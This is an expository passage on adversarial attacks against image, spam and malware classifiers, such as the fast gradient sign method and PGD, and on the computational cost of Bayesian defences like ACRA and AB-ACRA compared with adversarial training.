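# The computational cost of protecting image classifiers against attacks: in operation or in training

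## What does it mean to protect a classifier in operation or in training?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as a digit, a road sign or a diagnosis. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A training procedure sets these numbers using labelled examples. Training relies on the assumption that pictures arriving after deployment will resemble those in the training set, and someone who benefits from a wrong label has a strong reason to violate this assumption.

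In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, Biggio and Roli define an evasion attack as a manipulation of the input that gets past a trained classifier while it is in use, without changing the training data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the examples before the model learns from them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts both among the most widely studied attacks on machine learning, and revised its taxonomy of them in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

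Evasion also affects classifiers of data other than images. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, tested several common types of classifier against it. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give an example from email. When a spammer adds to each spam message one word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, the accuracy of a standard filter drops from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it misses rises from 19% to half.

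### An attack on handwritten digits

The usual first test for images is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Rios Insua and colleagues used a fairly simple convolutional network (the common kind of neural network for pictures) that read 99% of the digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 62% when they altered the pictures with a one-step attack. The network classified one of the altered pictures as a 7, though it still looks like a 2 to a person.

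Let $x$ be the clean input, the picture before any attack, and $x'$ the observed input, the picture that the classifier receives. If there was no attack, the two are equal. The classifier gets only $x'$, with no indication of whether an attacker has changed it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step attack, under the name fast gradient sign method:

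$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on the picture. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker keeps only the signs of these values and shifts all the pixels at once by the same small amount $\epsilon$, each in the direction that raises the loss.

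The attack takes little computation. It needs only a single back-propagation, the backward pass through the network that training performs anyway, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got one network to misread 89.4% of the attacked digits. Its average confidence on those mistakes was 97.6%, so a defender can't rely on low confidence to detect the attack.

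Still, Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method's purpose was speed and that it does not look for the best possible attack. A more patient attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied:

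$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes the attacker may make, often all those that alter no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The step size is $\alpha$. If a step leaves the allowed region around $x$, the projection $\Pi$ moves the picture to the nearest point in that region. When the limit applies to each pixel, the projection clips the pixel values.

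PGD can lower a classifier's accuracy much more than a single-step attack. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) ran both on an undefended MNIST network. Its accuracy was 96% on clean digits, 32% under one step and 6% under fifty steps of PGD. They limited the total size of the change, not the change in each pixel, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the 62% in the earlier example. An accuracy figure "under attack" therefore means little unless the attack is specified.

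It is less settled whether any attack is stronger than PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Rios Insua and colleagues cite later evidence that protecting against PGD is not enough for a full defence.

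Both formulas contain $\theta$, so an attacker needs the model's weights to use them. Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that real attackers often have those weights. This doubt is reasonable, but an attacker may not need them, because attacks made with one model can also work on another. Goodfellow and colleagues made attacked digits with one network and fed them to a second, which misread 40.9% of them. The error rate with direct access was 89.4%, but even the lower rate would make a system that reads cheques unusable.

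### How a classifier settles on a label

The network's output is a list of probabilities, one per label. Turning the list into a decision takes a second ingredient, the utility $u(\hat{y}, y)$: how good or bad it is, for whoever runs the classifier, to answer $\hat{y}$ when the truth is $y$. The classifier then picks the label with the highest expected utility,

$$\hat{y}^{*}(x) = \arg\max_{\hat{y}} \sum_{y} u(\hat{y}, y)\, p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}),$$

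where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. If a right answer is worth 1 and any wrong answer 0, this is simply the most probable label. With unequal stakes it may not be. Suppose a filter gives a message a 70% chance of being spam, and suppose that deleting an honest message costs 5 while delivering spam costs 1. Deleting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and delivering one of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the message goes through even though it is probably spam.

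The probability $p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$ deserves a closer look, because the defences discussed here alter it. Ordinary training produces one setting of the parameters and treats it as the truth. A Bayesian analysis keeps every setting in play and weights each by how well it fits. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, which expresses what the modeller believes about the parameters before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each setting. The result is the posterior distribution:

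$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta)\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$$

The posterior predictive distribution is the prediction averaged over that posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. Suppose three settings of the weights remain equally plausible after training, and they give a handwritten digit a 90%, an 80% and a 40% chance of being a 2. The posterior predictive probability of a 2 is their average, 70%. For a real network, this average is an integral that nobody can compute exactly, so the software draws settings from an approximation to the posterior and averages their predictions.

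This averaging did not by itself blunt the attack in Arce and colleagues' experiment, where the undefended network whose accuracy fell from 96% to 6% was Bayesian. The posterior represents uncertainty about the parameters but not about the image, so the formula treats any image it receives as the true input.

Under attack, the classifier maximises expected utility for $x'$ when it should do so for $x$. Rios Insua and colleagues note that, ideally, a defender who knew which attack had occurred could undo it, if it were reversible, and classify the recovered $x$. She usually knows neither the attack nor the original. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) presents a Bayesian framework for a defender who lacks precise knowledge of how the attacker behaves. Statistical Science published a later version, *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*,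 in 2024.

### Two places to add protection

The defender can put that missing knowledge into the system when the picture arrives or before the system goes into service.

A classifier protected in operation is trained on clean data in the usual way, and the extra work begins when an input $x'$ arrives. The defence computes which clean images an attacker might have turned into $x'$ and averages the model's predictions over them, giving more weight to the images an attacker would be more likely to turn into $x'$. This requires the attack channel $p(x' \mid x)$, a probability distribution over what an attacker does to a clean input. Arce and colleagues call such a defence reactive. Rios Insua and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include detecting attacks promptly, retraining often and having experts check the system's decisions, none of which involves reconstructing the input.

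In protection during training, or proactive defence, the defender simulates attacks while the model is still learning, and the model adjusts to them. Afterwards, the model classifies $x'$ directly, without first reconstructing the original picture.

The best-known method of this kind is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

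$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For a given picture and the current parameters, the inner part of the formula is a search for the allowed change $\delta$ that does the most harm. The outer part is a search for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, the inner search is a PGD attack. The software attacks each small batch of training pictures, then updates the parameters on the attacked versions. It has to compute new attacks each time, because a change that fooled the network earlier may not fool it after the parameters have changed.

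The early results were encouraging but limited. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with one-step attacks and cut the error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, they reached more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

If the worst-case loss in the min-max formula is close to zero, no change inside $\mathcal{S}$ will fool the model, at least on the data over which the formula averages. This guarantee does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Arce and colleagues relax this worst-case requirement by training against a distribution of attacks instead of the single worst one, though someone still has to choose the distribution.

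### What the defender pays

Comparing the two defences requires separating four kinds of cost, because a method may have a low cost of one kind and an impractically high cost of another.

The defender does the training computation once, before deployment, and repeats it only when the model needs retraining. The amount does not depend on how many images the model later classifies. Adversarial training adds its computation at this stage because it runs an attack before every parameter update.

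Every query requires computation and causes delay, but the two do not always increase together. A defence that checks a thousand candidate pictures in parallel may answer almost as quickly as one that checks a single candidate, but it does a thousand times the computation. A defence that improves one candidate through a thousand successive steps makes the user wait. For some systems, such as a car that has to read a road sign, the delay may rule out a method even if the operator could easily supply the computing power. Arce and colleagues report that, after proactive training, prediction is as fast as with a standard Bayesian model.

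Reactive methods can need a lot of memory. The simplest one that Arce and colleagues consider uses the training pictures as the candidates for $x$, so it needs access to the whole training set for every query. The 60,000 training digits of MNIST take up only about 47 megabytes at one byte per pixel, but a million colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels would take up about 150 gigabytes.

Modelling effort is human work, and faster processors do little to speed it up. Rios Insua and colleagues ask the defender to assess what the attacker wants, what he knows about the system and which parts of the input he can change. Adversarial training needs these judgements to fix $\mathcal{S}$. A Bayesian defence in operation needs them to model the attack channel, and also needs a description of what clean pictures look like. Measurements of computing time do not reveal mistakes in this work, which appear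 later as attacks that the defence does not stop.

### Why an image counts as high-dimensional

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, and each number counts as one dimension. An MNIST digit has 28 by 28 pixels with one brightness value each, so it has 784 dimensions. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers of photographs, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 dimensions, or 192 times as many.

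Goodfellow and colleagues explain why a large number of input values helps the attacker. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ input values by a weight and adding the results. The attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows in proportion to $n$ even though no value changes by more than $\epsilon$, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. In an additive model of this kind, trained to tell 3s from 7s, the one-step attack at $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argue that deep networks, though not additive, behave similarly enough for the same attack to work.

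Random changes achieve far less, because their effects on the score mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, random shifts of $\epsilon$ typically move the score by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The deliberate attack is then stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for the colour picture. Training a model on noisy pictures is therefore unlikely to protect it well against deliberate attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with two kinds of random noise, the error rates under the one-step attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as for the unprotected network.

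It is hard for a defender to recover the clean picture from $x'$ because there are so many possibilities. Even if an attacker can only move each value of an MNIST digit up or down by a fixed amount, he has $2^{784}$ changes to choose from, or about $10^{236}$. He doesn't have to search through them, because one backward pass gives him all 784 signs. The defender has just as many candidates for the clean picture but can't compute the signs this way, because the attack formula requires the clean picture and its correct label, and she has neither.

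## How can a classifier average over the attacks an input may have suffered?

The idea of working back from an observed input to its possible originals comes from spam filtering, where it appeared ten years before the attacks on handwritten digits. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a defender who wants correct labels and a spammer who wants messages delivered.

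A game-theoretic solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. Computing one is infeasible in general here, because each of the defender's possible strategies is a whole classifier. With a vocabulary of ten words, each either present or absent, there are 1,024 possible messages and about $10^{308}$ ways to label them. Dalvi and colleagues therefore limited the game to three moves, in which the defender trains an ordinary filter on clean mail, the spammer finds his best attack on that filter, and the defender finds her best reply.

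### A filter that computes the spammer's move

Their filter was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the words of a message as independent of one another once the label is known. Each word therefore adds a fixed amount to a score, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message when its score exceeds a threshold.

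The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a message's score below the threshold. If the score is 3.0 above the threshold and the most innocent words available lower the score by 1.2 each, he has to add three. He makes the changes only if they cost less than delivery is worth. In the simplest setting that Dalvi and colleagues tested, each added word cost 1 and a delivered message brought in 20, so he could add about twenty words before the cost outweighed the gain.

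The defender answers by correcting one probability. An ordinary filter estimates from clean mail how often spam takes the form $x'$, but after an attack this frequency is different:

$$p_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x} p(x' \mid x, \text{spam})\; p(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The sum runs over every message $x$ that the spammer may have written, and each term is the probability that he wrote $x$ times the probability that he then changed it into $x'$. Legitimate senders don't disguise their mail, so the calculation for legitimate mail stays the same. The defender in this model can compute exactly how the spammer would change each message, so $p(x' \mid x, \text{spam})$ is 1 if the spammer would change $x$ into $x'$ and 0 otherwise.

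This worked well on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer had added words. The corrected filter missed 93 spam messages after the attack and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the correction reduced the number of missed messages from 408 to 164. It took less than five milliseconds per message on average in both settings.

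However, each side must know everything relevant about the other to arrive at those ones and zeros. The spammer needs the filter's probabilities, and the defender needs the spammer's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess. A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how he could learn enough about it to attack. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, object to assuming such knowledge on either side, because people in a security contest have good reason to hide what they know and want.

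A rough guess about the attacker can cause serious errors when the model allows only weights of one or zero. A defender who is slightly wrong about which word the spammer prefers to add may give zero weight to the message he started from.

### Forecasting an attacker whose aims and beliefs are unknown

Naveiro and colleagues replace the ones and zeros with probabilities, using a method called adversarial risk analysis (ARA), which they trace to a 2009 paper by Rios Insua, Rios and Banks. ARA advises only one side, here the defender, who maximises her expected utility and treats the attacker's choice as a random event. She finds the probabilities of his choices by solving his decision problem many times, each time with a different guess at his aims and beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues worked out the method for two classes and a filter like naive Bayes. Gallego and colleagues extended it to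 several classes and to other classifiers, including neural networks.

The calculation starts with what the attacker himself would work out. He has an input $x$ with a harmful label $y$, say a trojan (a malicious program that poses as a useful one), and can turn it into various inputs $z$, one of which is $x$ itself. He gains only if the classifier gives the trojan a harmless label. His expected utility from choosing $z$ is

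$$\mathrm{EU}(z) = \sum_{\hat{y}\ \text{harmless}} u_A(\hat{y}, y)\; q(\hat{y} \mid z),$$

where $u_A(\hat{y}, y)$ is his gain if the classifier answers $\hat{y}$, and $q(\hat{y} \mid z)$ is the probability he gives to that answer. Suppose that passing as benign is worth 0.7 to him. If he thinks that the unaltered trojan has a 20% chance of passing and an altered version a 60% chance, his expected utilities are 0.14 and 0.42, so he alters it.

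The defender knows neither $u_A$ nor $q$, so she puts a probability distribution on each. Both can lie between 0 and 1, once she has scaled the utilities to that range, and the beta distribution is a flexible family on this interval. She picks a mean $\mu$, which is her best guess, and a variance $v$, which expresses how unsure she is. The two parameters of the beta distribution follow from these:

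$$\alpha = \frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)}{v} - \mu, \qquad \beta = \alpha\,\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}$$

Naveiro and colleagues cap the variance, because if it is too large the distribution piles up near 0 and 1, which makes no sense as a guess at the attacker's belief. If the defender's best guess is 0.3 and she uses a tenth of the largest variance allowed, then $\alpha$ is 12.7 and $\beta$ about 29.6. Roughly two thirds of the values she draws lie between 0.23 and 0.37.

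Each draw gives her one fully specified attacker, and she can solve his problem as if she knew him:

$$x'_k = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{\hat{y}\ \text{harmless}} u_A^{(k)}(\hat{y}, y)\; q^{(k)}(\hat{y} \mid z), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

After $K$ draws, the defender uses the share that ended in $x'$ to estimate $p(x' \mid x, y)$, the probability that the attacker turns this input into $x'$. The estimate converges on the true value under her model as $K$ grows. Naveiro and colleagues used 1,000 draws in their main comparisons.

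In these models the attacker leaves harmless inputs alone, because he has nothing to gain from them. The attack channel therefore combines two cases, weighted by how likely each label is for a clean input $x$:

$$p(x' \mid x) = \sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} p(x' \mid x, y)\,p(y \mid x) \;+\; \mathbb{1}[x' = x] \sum_{y\ \text{harmless}} p(y \mid x)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[x' = x]$ equals 1 if the two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ.

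The attacker's beliefs $q$ are much harder to model than his utilities. What he expects from the classifier depends on how he thinks the defender has protected it, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues advise the defender to stop at the level where she has no more information and use a noninformative distribution there.

In practice, both papers stop almost immediately. Gallego and colleagues take inputs close to $z$, average the ordinary classifier's predictions over them, and use the result as the mean of the beta distribution for $q(\hat{y} \mid z)$. In effect, the defender assumes that the attacker expects to face the ordinary classifier, crudely adjusted for tampering.

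Repeated adaptation by attacker and classifier does not necessarily reach a stable state. Dalvi and colleagues let a filter and a spammer who adds words to his messages respond to each other over many rounds. The spammer overused certain innocent words until the filter began to treat them as suspicious. He then stopped using them until they looked innocent again, and the cycle repeated. The filter's average utility kept alternating between two values.

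### Two decision rules

How the defender uses the attack channel depends on what her classifier has learned. A generative classifier, such as naive Bayes, learns what the inputs of each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and how common each class is, $p(y)$. For such a classifier Naveiro and colleagues put their probabilities into the sum from 2004. Writing $+$ for malicious and $-$ for innocent, the rule is

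$$\hat{y}^{*}(x') = \arg\max_{\hat{y}} \Big[ u(\hat{y}, +)\,p(+) \sum_{x} p(x' \mid x, +)\,p(x \mid +) \;+\; u(\hat{y}, -)\,p(-)\,p(x' \mid -) \Big].$$

This method, called ACRA, weights every possible origin of $x'$ by how likely the attacker was to start from it and change it into $x'$. If the defender knew the attacker's utilities and beliefs, every $p(x' \mid x, +)$ would be 0 or 1 and the rule would reduce to the one of Dalvi and colleagues, as *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) points out.

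A discriminative classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$ directly and has no description of what the inputs look like. The networks that read digits in the earlier examples are of this kind. Gallego and colleagues average such a classifier's predictions over the origin distribution $p(x \mid x')$:

$$\hat{y}^{*}(x') = \arg\max_{\hat{y}} \sum_{y} u(\hat{y}, y) \sum_{x} p(y \mid x)\,p(x \mid x') \;\approx\; \arg\max_{\hat{y}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{y} u(\hat{y}, y)\,p(y \mid x_n)$$

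On the right, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are random draws from the origin distribution. The defender guesses the clean input $N$ times, classifies each guess with the model she already has, and averages the outputs. If she changes her assumptions about the attacker, she only has to change how she draws the guesses.

### Sampling the clean inputs behind an observed one

The attacker model runs forwards, from a clean input to an attacked one, but the average needs draws in the opposite direction. A defender could avoid the problem by choosing an origin distribution without modelling the attacker, for example one that gives equal weight to every input within a certain distance of $x'$. Gallego and colleagues offer this as a first approximation. Their full method, AB-ACRA, uses Bayes' rule, by which

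$$p(x \mid x') \propto p(x' \mid x)\, p(x).$$

This brings in one more ingredient, the distribution $p(x)$ of clean inputs. The defender can estimate it from the training data, provided that nobody has tampered with them, by training a generative model that produces new examples of the same kind. She can then sample origins by simulation alone:

1. Draw a clean input $x$ from $p(x)$.
2. Draw a label $y$ for it from the classifier's probabilities $p(y \mid x)$.
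3. If the label is harmless, leave $x$ as it is. If it is harmful, draw the attacker's utilities and beliefs, solve his problem, and apply the attack he would choose. Call the result $\tilde{x}'$.
4. Keep $x$ if $\tilde{x}'$ is identical to the observed input $x'$. Otherwise discard it and start again.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. To see that it gives the right distribution, consider how often a particular $x$ comes through. The sampler proposes it with probability $p(x)$ and keeps it only if the simulated attack turns it into $x'$, which happens with probability $p(x' \mid x)$. Hence

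$$p(x \mid \text{kept}) \;\propto\; p(\text{kept} \mid x)\,p(x) \;=\; p(x' \mid x)\,p(x) \;\propto\; p(x \mid x').$$

By the same argument, the share of proposals the defender keeps equals the overall probability that an input reaches her as $x'$. If that probability is one in a million, she has to simulate about a million attacks for each proposal she keeps.

When features are continuous, a simulated input almost never matches the observed one exactly. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) therefore keeps $x$ if the simulated input is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the observed one. A larger tolerance accepts more proposals, but the draws follow $p(x \mid x')$ less closely.

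Even near matches become rare as the number of features grows. A common remedy is to compare only a few summary statistics $s(\cdot)$, which should capture what is relevant in the input:

$$\phi\big(s(\tilde{x}'),\, s(x')\big) \le \delta$$

Here $\phi$ measures the distance between the two summaries. Gallego and colleagues say that the choice of statistics depends on the problem, and they give no general method for making it.

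### An example with three words

Suppose a spam filter looks for only three words, "prize", "thanks" and "meeting", and that blocking a legitimate message is as bad as delivering spam. A message arrives with "prize" and "meeting" but without "thanks". In clean mail, 30% of messages with this combination are spam, so an unprotected filter delivers it.

Now suppose that spammers may have added one word to their messages. A spammer has no reason to add "prize", which makes a message look more suspicious. So either the message is unchanged, or it originally contained only "prize" and a spammer added "meeting".

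The defender draws 1,000 clean messages. Of these, 200 contain only "prize", and 180 of the 200 are spam. A spammer could add either "meeting" or "thanks" to such a message. The defender thinks, but isn't sure, that the spammer considers "meeting" safer. When she draws samples of his possible beliefs, he picks "meeting" in 70% of them, so 126 of the 180 spam messages become the observed combination of "prize" and "meeting".

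Another 50 messages contain both "prize" and "meeting" from the start. The 15 spam messages among them drop out of the count because their senders add "thanks" to look even more innocent. The 35 legitimate ones stay as they are.

The sampler kept 126 + 35 = 161 of the 1,000 messages. The origin distribution therefore gives a probability of 126/161, or 78%, to "prize" alone and 22% to the message as it arrived. A clean message with only "prize" is spam 90% of the time, so the averaged probability of spam is 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.3, or about 0.77, and the protected filter blocks the message that the unprotected one delivered.

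A defender who insisted on exact knowledge would have to decide which word the spammer prefers. If she wrongly chose "thanks", she would calculate that none of the 180 spam messages could have turned into the observed one, and she would classify it as legitimate with certainty.

The example also shows a weakness in the rule for discriminative classifiers. All 126 altered messages are spam and all 35 unaltered ones are legitimate, so the correct probability of spam is 126/161, or 78%. The generative rule gives this answer. The discriminative rule gives 77% because it assigns each origin its usual probability of being spam and ignores that, in this model, only spammers alter their messages.

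A difference of one percentage point is harmless, but the difference can be much larger. If only half of the messages with "prize" alone were spam, 70 altered spam messages would arrive alongside the 35 legitimate ones. The correct probability would be 67%, but the average would be 43%, so the filter would deliver the message. The defender can correct this without extra sampling, because the sampler already draws a label for every message and she can count the labels of the accepted ones.

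### Tests on malware

Gallego and colleagues tested AB-ACRA on classifying computer programs as trojans, adware, viruses or benign software. Half of the programs were malicious. The classifier was a multinomial regression, a linear model that gives a probability for each class. It used 76 yes-or-no features, such as whether a program's code contains a certain keyword or call to the operating system. An attacker could disguise a malicious program by changing some of these features. Without a defence, accuracy fell from 69% on unaltered programs to 53% after one change and 42% after four.

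In the test of the defence, the attacker could change one feature. Each accuracy below is an average over ten random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Defence | Test programs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 0.68 |
| None | Attacked | 0.52 |
| Equal weight to every program one feature away | Attacked | 0.52 |
| AB-ACRA | Attacked | 0.66 |

The attacker model recovered 14 of the 16 lost percentage points, while the average with equal weights recovered none. Gallego and colleagues attribute the difference to modelling the attacker explicitly. Equal weights may fail because they give the original program too little influence. Every program has 76 neighbours that differ from it in one feature, and if the attacker has changed one feature, only one of these neighbours is the original. The other 75 make up almost the whole average, and most of them will get much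 the same label as the disguised program.

AB-ACRA compared programs on only the 12 of 76 features with the largest weights in the classifier. Twelve yes-or-no features allow 4,096 combinations, whereas 76 allow about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, so matches are much more common with 12. The final comparison used a tolerance of 1. If the distance between two programs is the number of these 12 features on which they differ, a tolerance of 1 accepts 13 of the 4,096 combinations and a tolerance of 2 accepts 79. Gallego and colleagues found that a smaller tolerance gave higher accuracy but needed more computation, and chose 1 because it gave reasonable results in moderate time.

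The number of draws mattered less. At a tolerance of 2, five draws per program were enough to beat the undefended classifier on attacked programs, and accuracy soon levelled off as the number rose. Finding acceptable draws is the computationally demanding part, since getting five may require rejecting a great many others.

The 0.66 is limited evidence for two reasons. First, uncertainty about the attacker's utilities had no effect on his choices, because there was only one harmless class. His gain from passing as benign multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same number, so it doesn't change which option is best. Second, the result therefore depended entirely on modelling his beliefs, and the defender's distributions for those had his actual beliefs as their mean, with a tenth of the largest variance allowed. The attacker did have the advantage of knowing the classifier's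 true probabilities.

### Tests on spam

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA against the one-word attack on email that Rios Insua and colleagues later used as an example. They used 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam, and the filter recorded which of 54 words each email contained. The attack adds at most one word, so an email that contains ten of these words was originally either the same email or one of ten versions with one word fewer. With only eleven possible originals, the defence could sum over all of them.

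The defender sampled the attacker's gain from a delivered message from a distribution with a mean of 5, his penalty for adding a word from between 0.4 and 0.6, and a coefficient for his appetite for risk. Over 100 random splits of the data, ACRA classified 91.9% of the attacked emails correctly. It missed 17.7% of the spam, while the undefended filter missed half. ACRA also blocked 1.9% of the legitimate mail. The results table gives 68% for the undefended filter, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 6.8%, which fits the accuracy listed beside it.

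ACRA thus did better on attacked mail than the ordinary filter did on clean mail, where its accuracy was 88.6%. Naveiro and colleagues explain that adding a word is so easy for the spammer in their model that he almost never sends a message unaltered. When a legitimate email happens to look like typical spam, ACRA therefore considers it unlikely to be unaltered spam. Dalvi and colleagues had noticed the same effect in 2004. However, the effect depends on spammers altering nearly every message, and any spam sent unaltered would be more likely to get past ACRA.

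The defence can also save computation by sampling some of the possible origins instead of summing over all of them. With a sample half the size of the full set, accuracy was 90.5%, and with a tenth it was 84.1%, still above the 76.1% of the undefended filter. Naveiro and colleagues used the half-size sample against a spammer who could add two words, on three collections of email:

| Collection | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, ACRA | Spam missed, undefended | Spam missed, ACRA |
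|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

The undefended filter still had 80% accuracy on Ling-Spam although it caught no spam, because only about a sixth of that collection is spam. The share of spam a filter misses is more informative than its accuracy.

Unlike the malware test, this study examined what happens when the defender is wrong about the attacker's beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues gave the spammer probabilities that differed from the ones the defender expected, and compared ACRA with the game-theoretic solution, which treats the defender's expectation as a known fact. When the spammer behaved as expected, the two performed alike, though ACRA did somewhat worse if the defender allowed for more uncertainty than there was. When the spammer departed further from the defender's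 expectation, the game-theoretic solution lost accuracy and ACRA held up better. ACRA's accuracy stayed above 89% when the departures followed a beta distribution, the kind ACRA assumes, and above 87% when they followed a uniform one. These experiments varied only the spammer's beliefs, so they don't cover a spammer who uses a kind of change the defender has not thought of, such as misspelling words when the defender expects added words.

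These results are all for naive Bayes, a generative classifier. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* reports a test of the sampler for discriminative classifiers on the same 4,601 emails and 54 words, using naive Bayes, logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest. For each email, the defence drew 20 possible originals, accepting a simulated message if it matched the email to within a tolerance of 1 on the 11 most relevant words. To choose these words, the experimenters measured how much accuracy dropped without each one.

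The defence recovered most of the accuracy that each of the four models had lost to the attack. With the defence, naive Bayes again did better on attacked mail than it did on clean mail without it. As in the malware test, the means of the defender's beta distributions were the attacker's actual probabilities, so the result shows that the sampler works with different kinds of classifier when the defender's assumptions about the attacker are roughly correct.

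## Why does that average become intractable for images?

The tests on spam and malware used inputs with 54 and 76 yes-or-no features. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels, and Gallego and colleagues consider AB-ACRA clearly infeasible for images. Their argument combines several difficulties, but they give no measurements to support it. A defender can get around some of these difficulties much more easily than others.

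### Listing the possible originals

The most direct way to compute the average is to go through every clean input that could have produced $x'$. Their number depends on what the attacker may change. For example, a filter might describe an email by 54 words, each present or absent. If the attacker changed at most one word, the original is either the message as it arrived or one of the 54 messages that differ from it in one word, which makes 55 possibilities. If the attacker changed at most two, there are another 1,431, for a total of 1,486. Without a limit, there are $2^{54}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$.

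For MNIST there are $256^{784}$ possible images, about $10^{1888}$. Nearly all of them look like noise, but considering only the images close to $x'$ still leaves too many to average over. Even if no pixel has changed by more than one grey level, which nobody would notice, there are up to $3^{784}$ possible originals, or about $10^{374}$. If pixels can change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, each pixel has up to 129 possible values and the number of originals rises to about $10^{1655}$.

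One remedy in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* is to limit how far an attack can move the input. This shortens the list of possible originals enough only if the limit applies to the number of changed pixels. If the attacker changed at most one pixel, there are 1 + 784 × 255 = 199,921 possible originals, and a small network can classify them all. One-pixel attacks exist and can seriously reduce accuracy. With two changed pixels, however, the list grows to about 20 billion. The fast gradient sign method and PGD can change every pixel slightly, so a defender who relies on such a short list has no protection against them.

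### Getting samples of the original

Random sampling avoids the full list. The defender can estimate the probability that $x'$ shows a 2 by averaging the classifier's predictions over $N$ independent draws from the origin distribution $p(x \mid x')$. The typical error of this average is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions. Predictions lie between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, and 100 draws give a typical error of at most 0.05. This bound is the same for a picture with 784 values and one with 150,528. If the defender were given 100 such draws, the size of the picture would affect only the time it takes to classify them.

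The difficulty lies in getting the draws, because the rejection sampler keeps a clean input only if a simulated attack turns it into $x'$. As a toy case, suppose that each coordinate of the simulated input matches the observed one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All $d$ coordinates then match with probability $0.9^d$. If $a$ is this acceptance rate, the sampler needs about $N/a$ simulations to get $N$ draws, so the cost per query is roughly

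$$\text{cost per query} \approx \frac{N}{a}\,\big(c_{\text{draw}} + c_{\text{attack}}\big),$$

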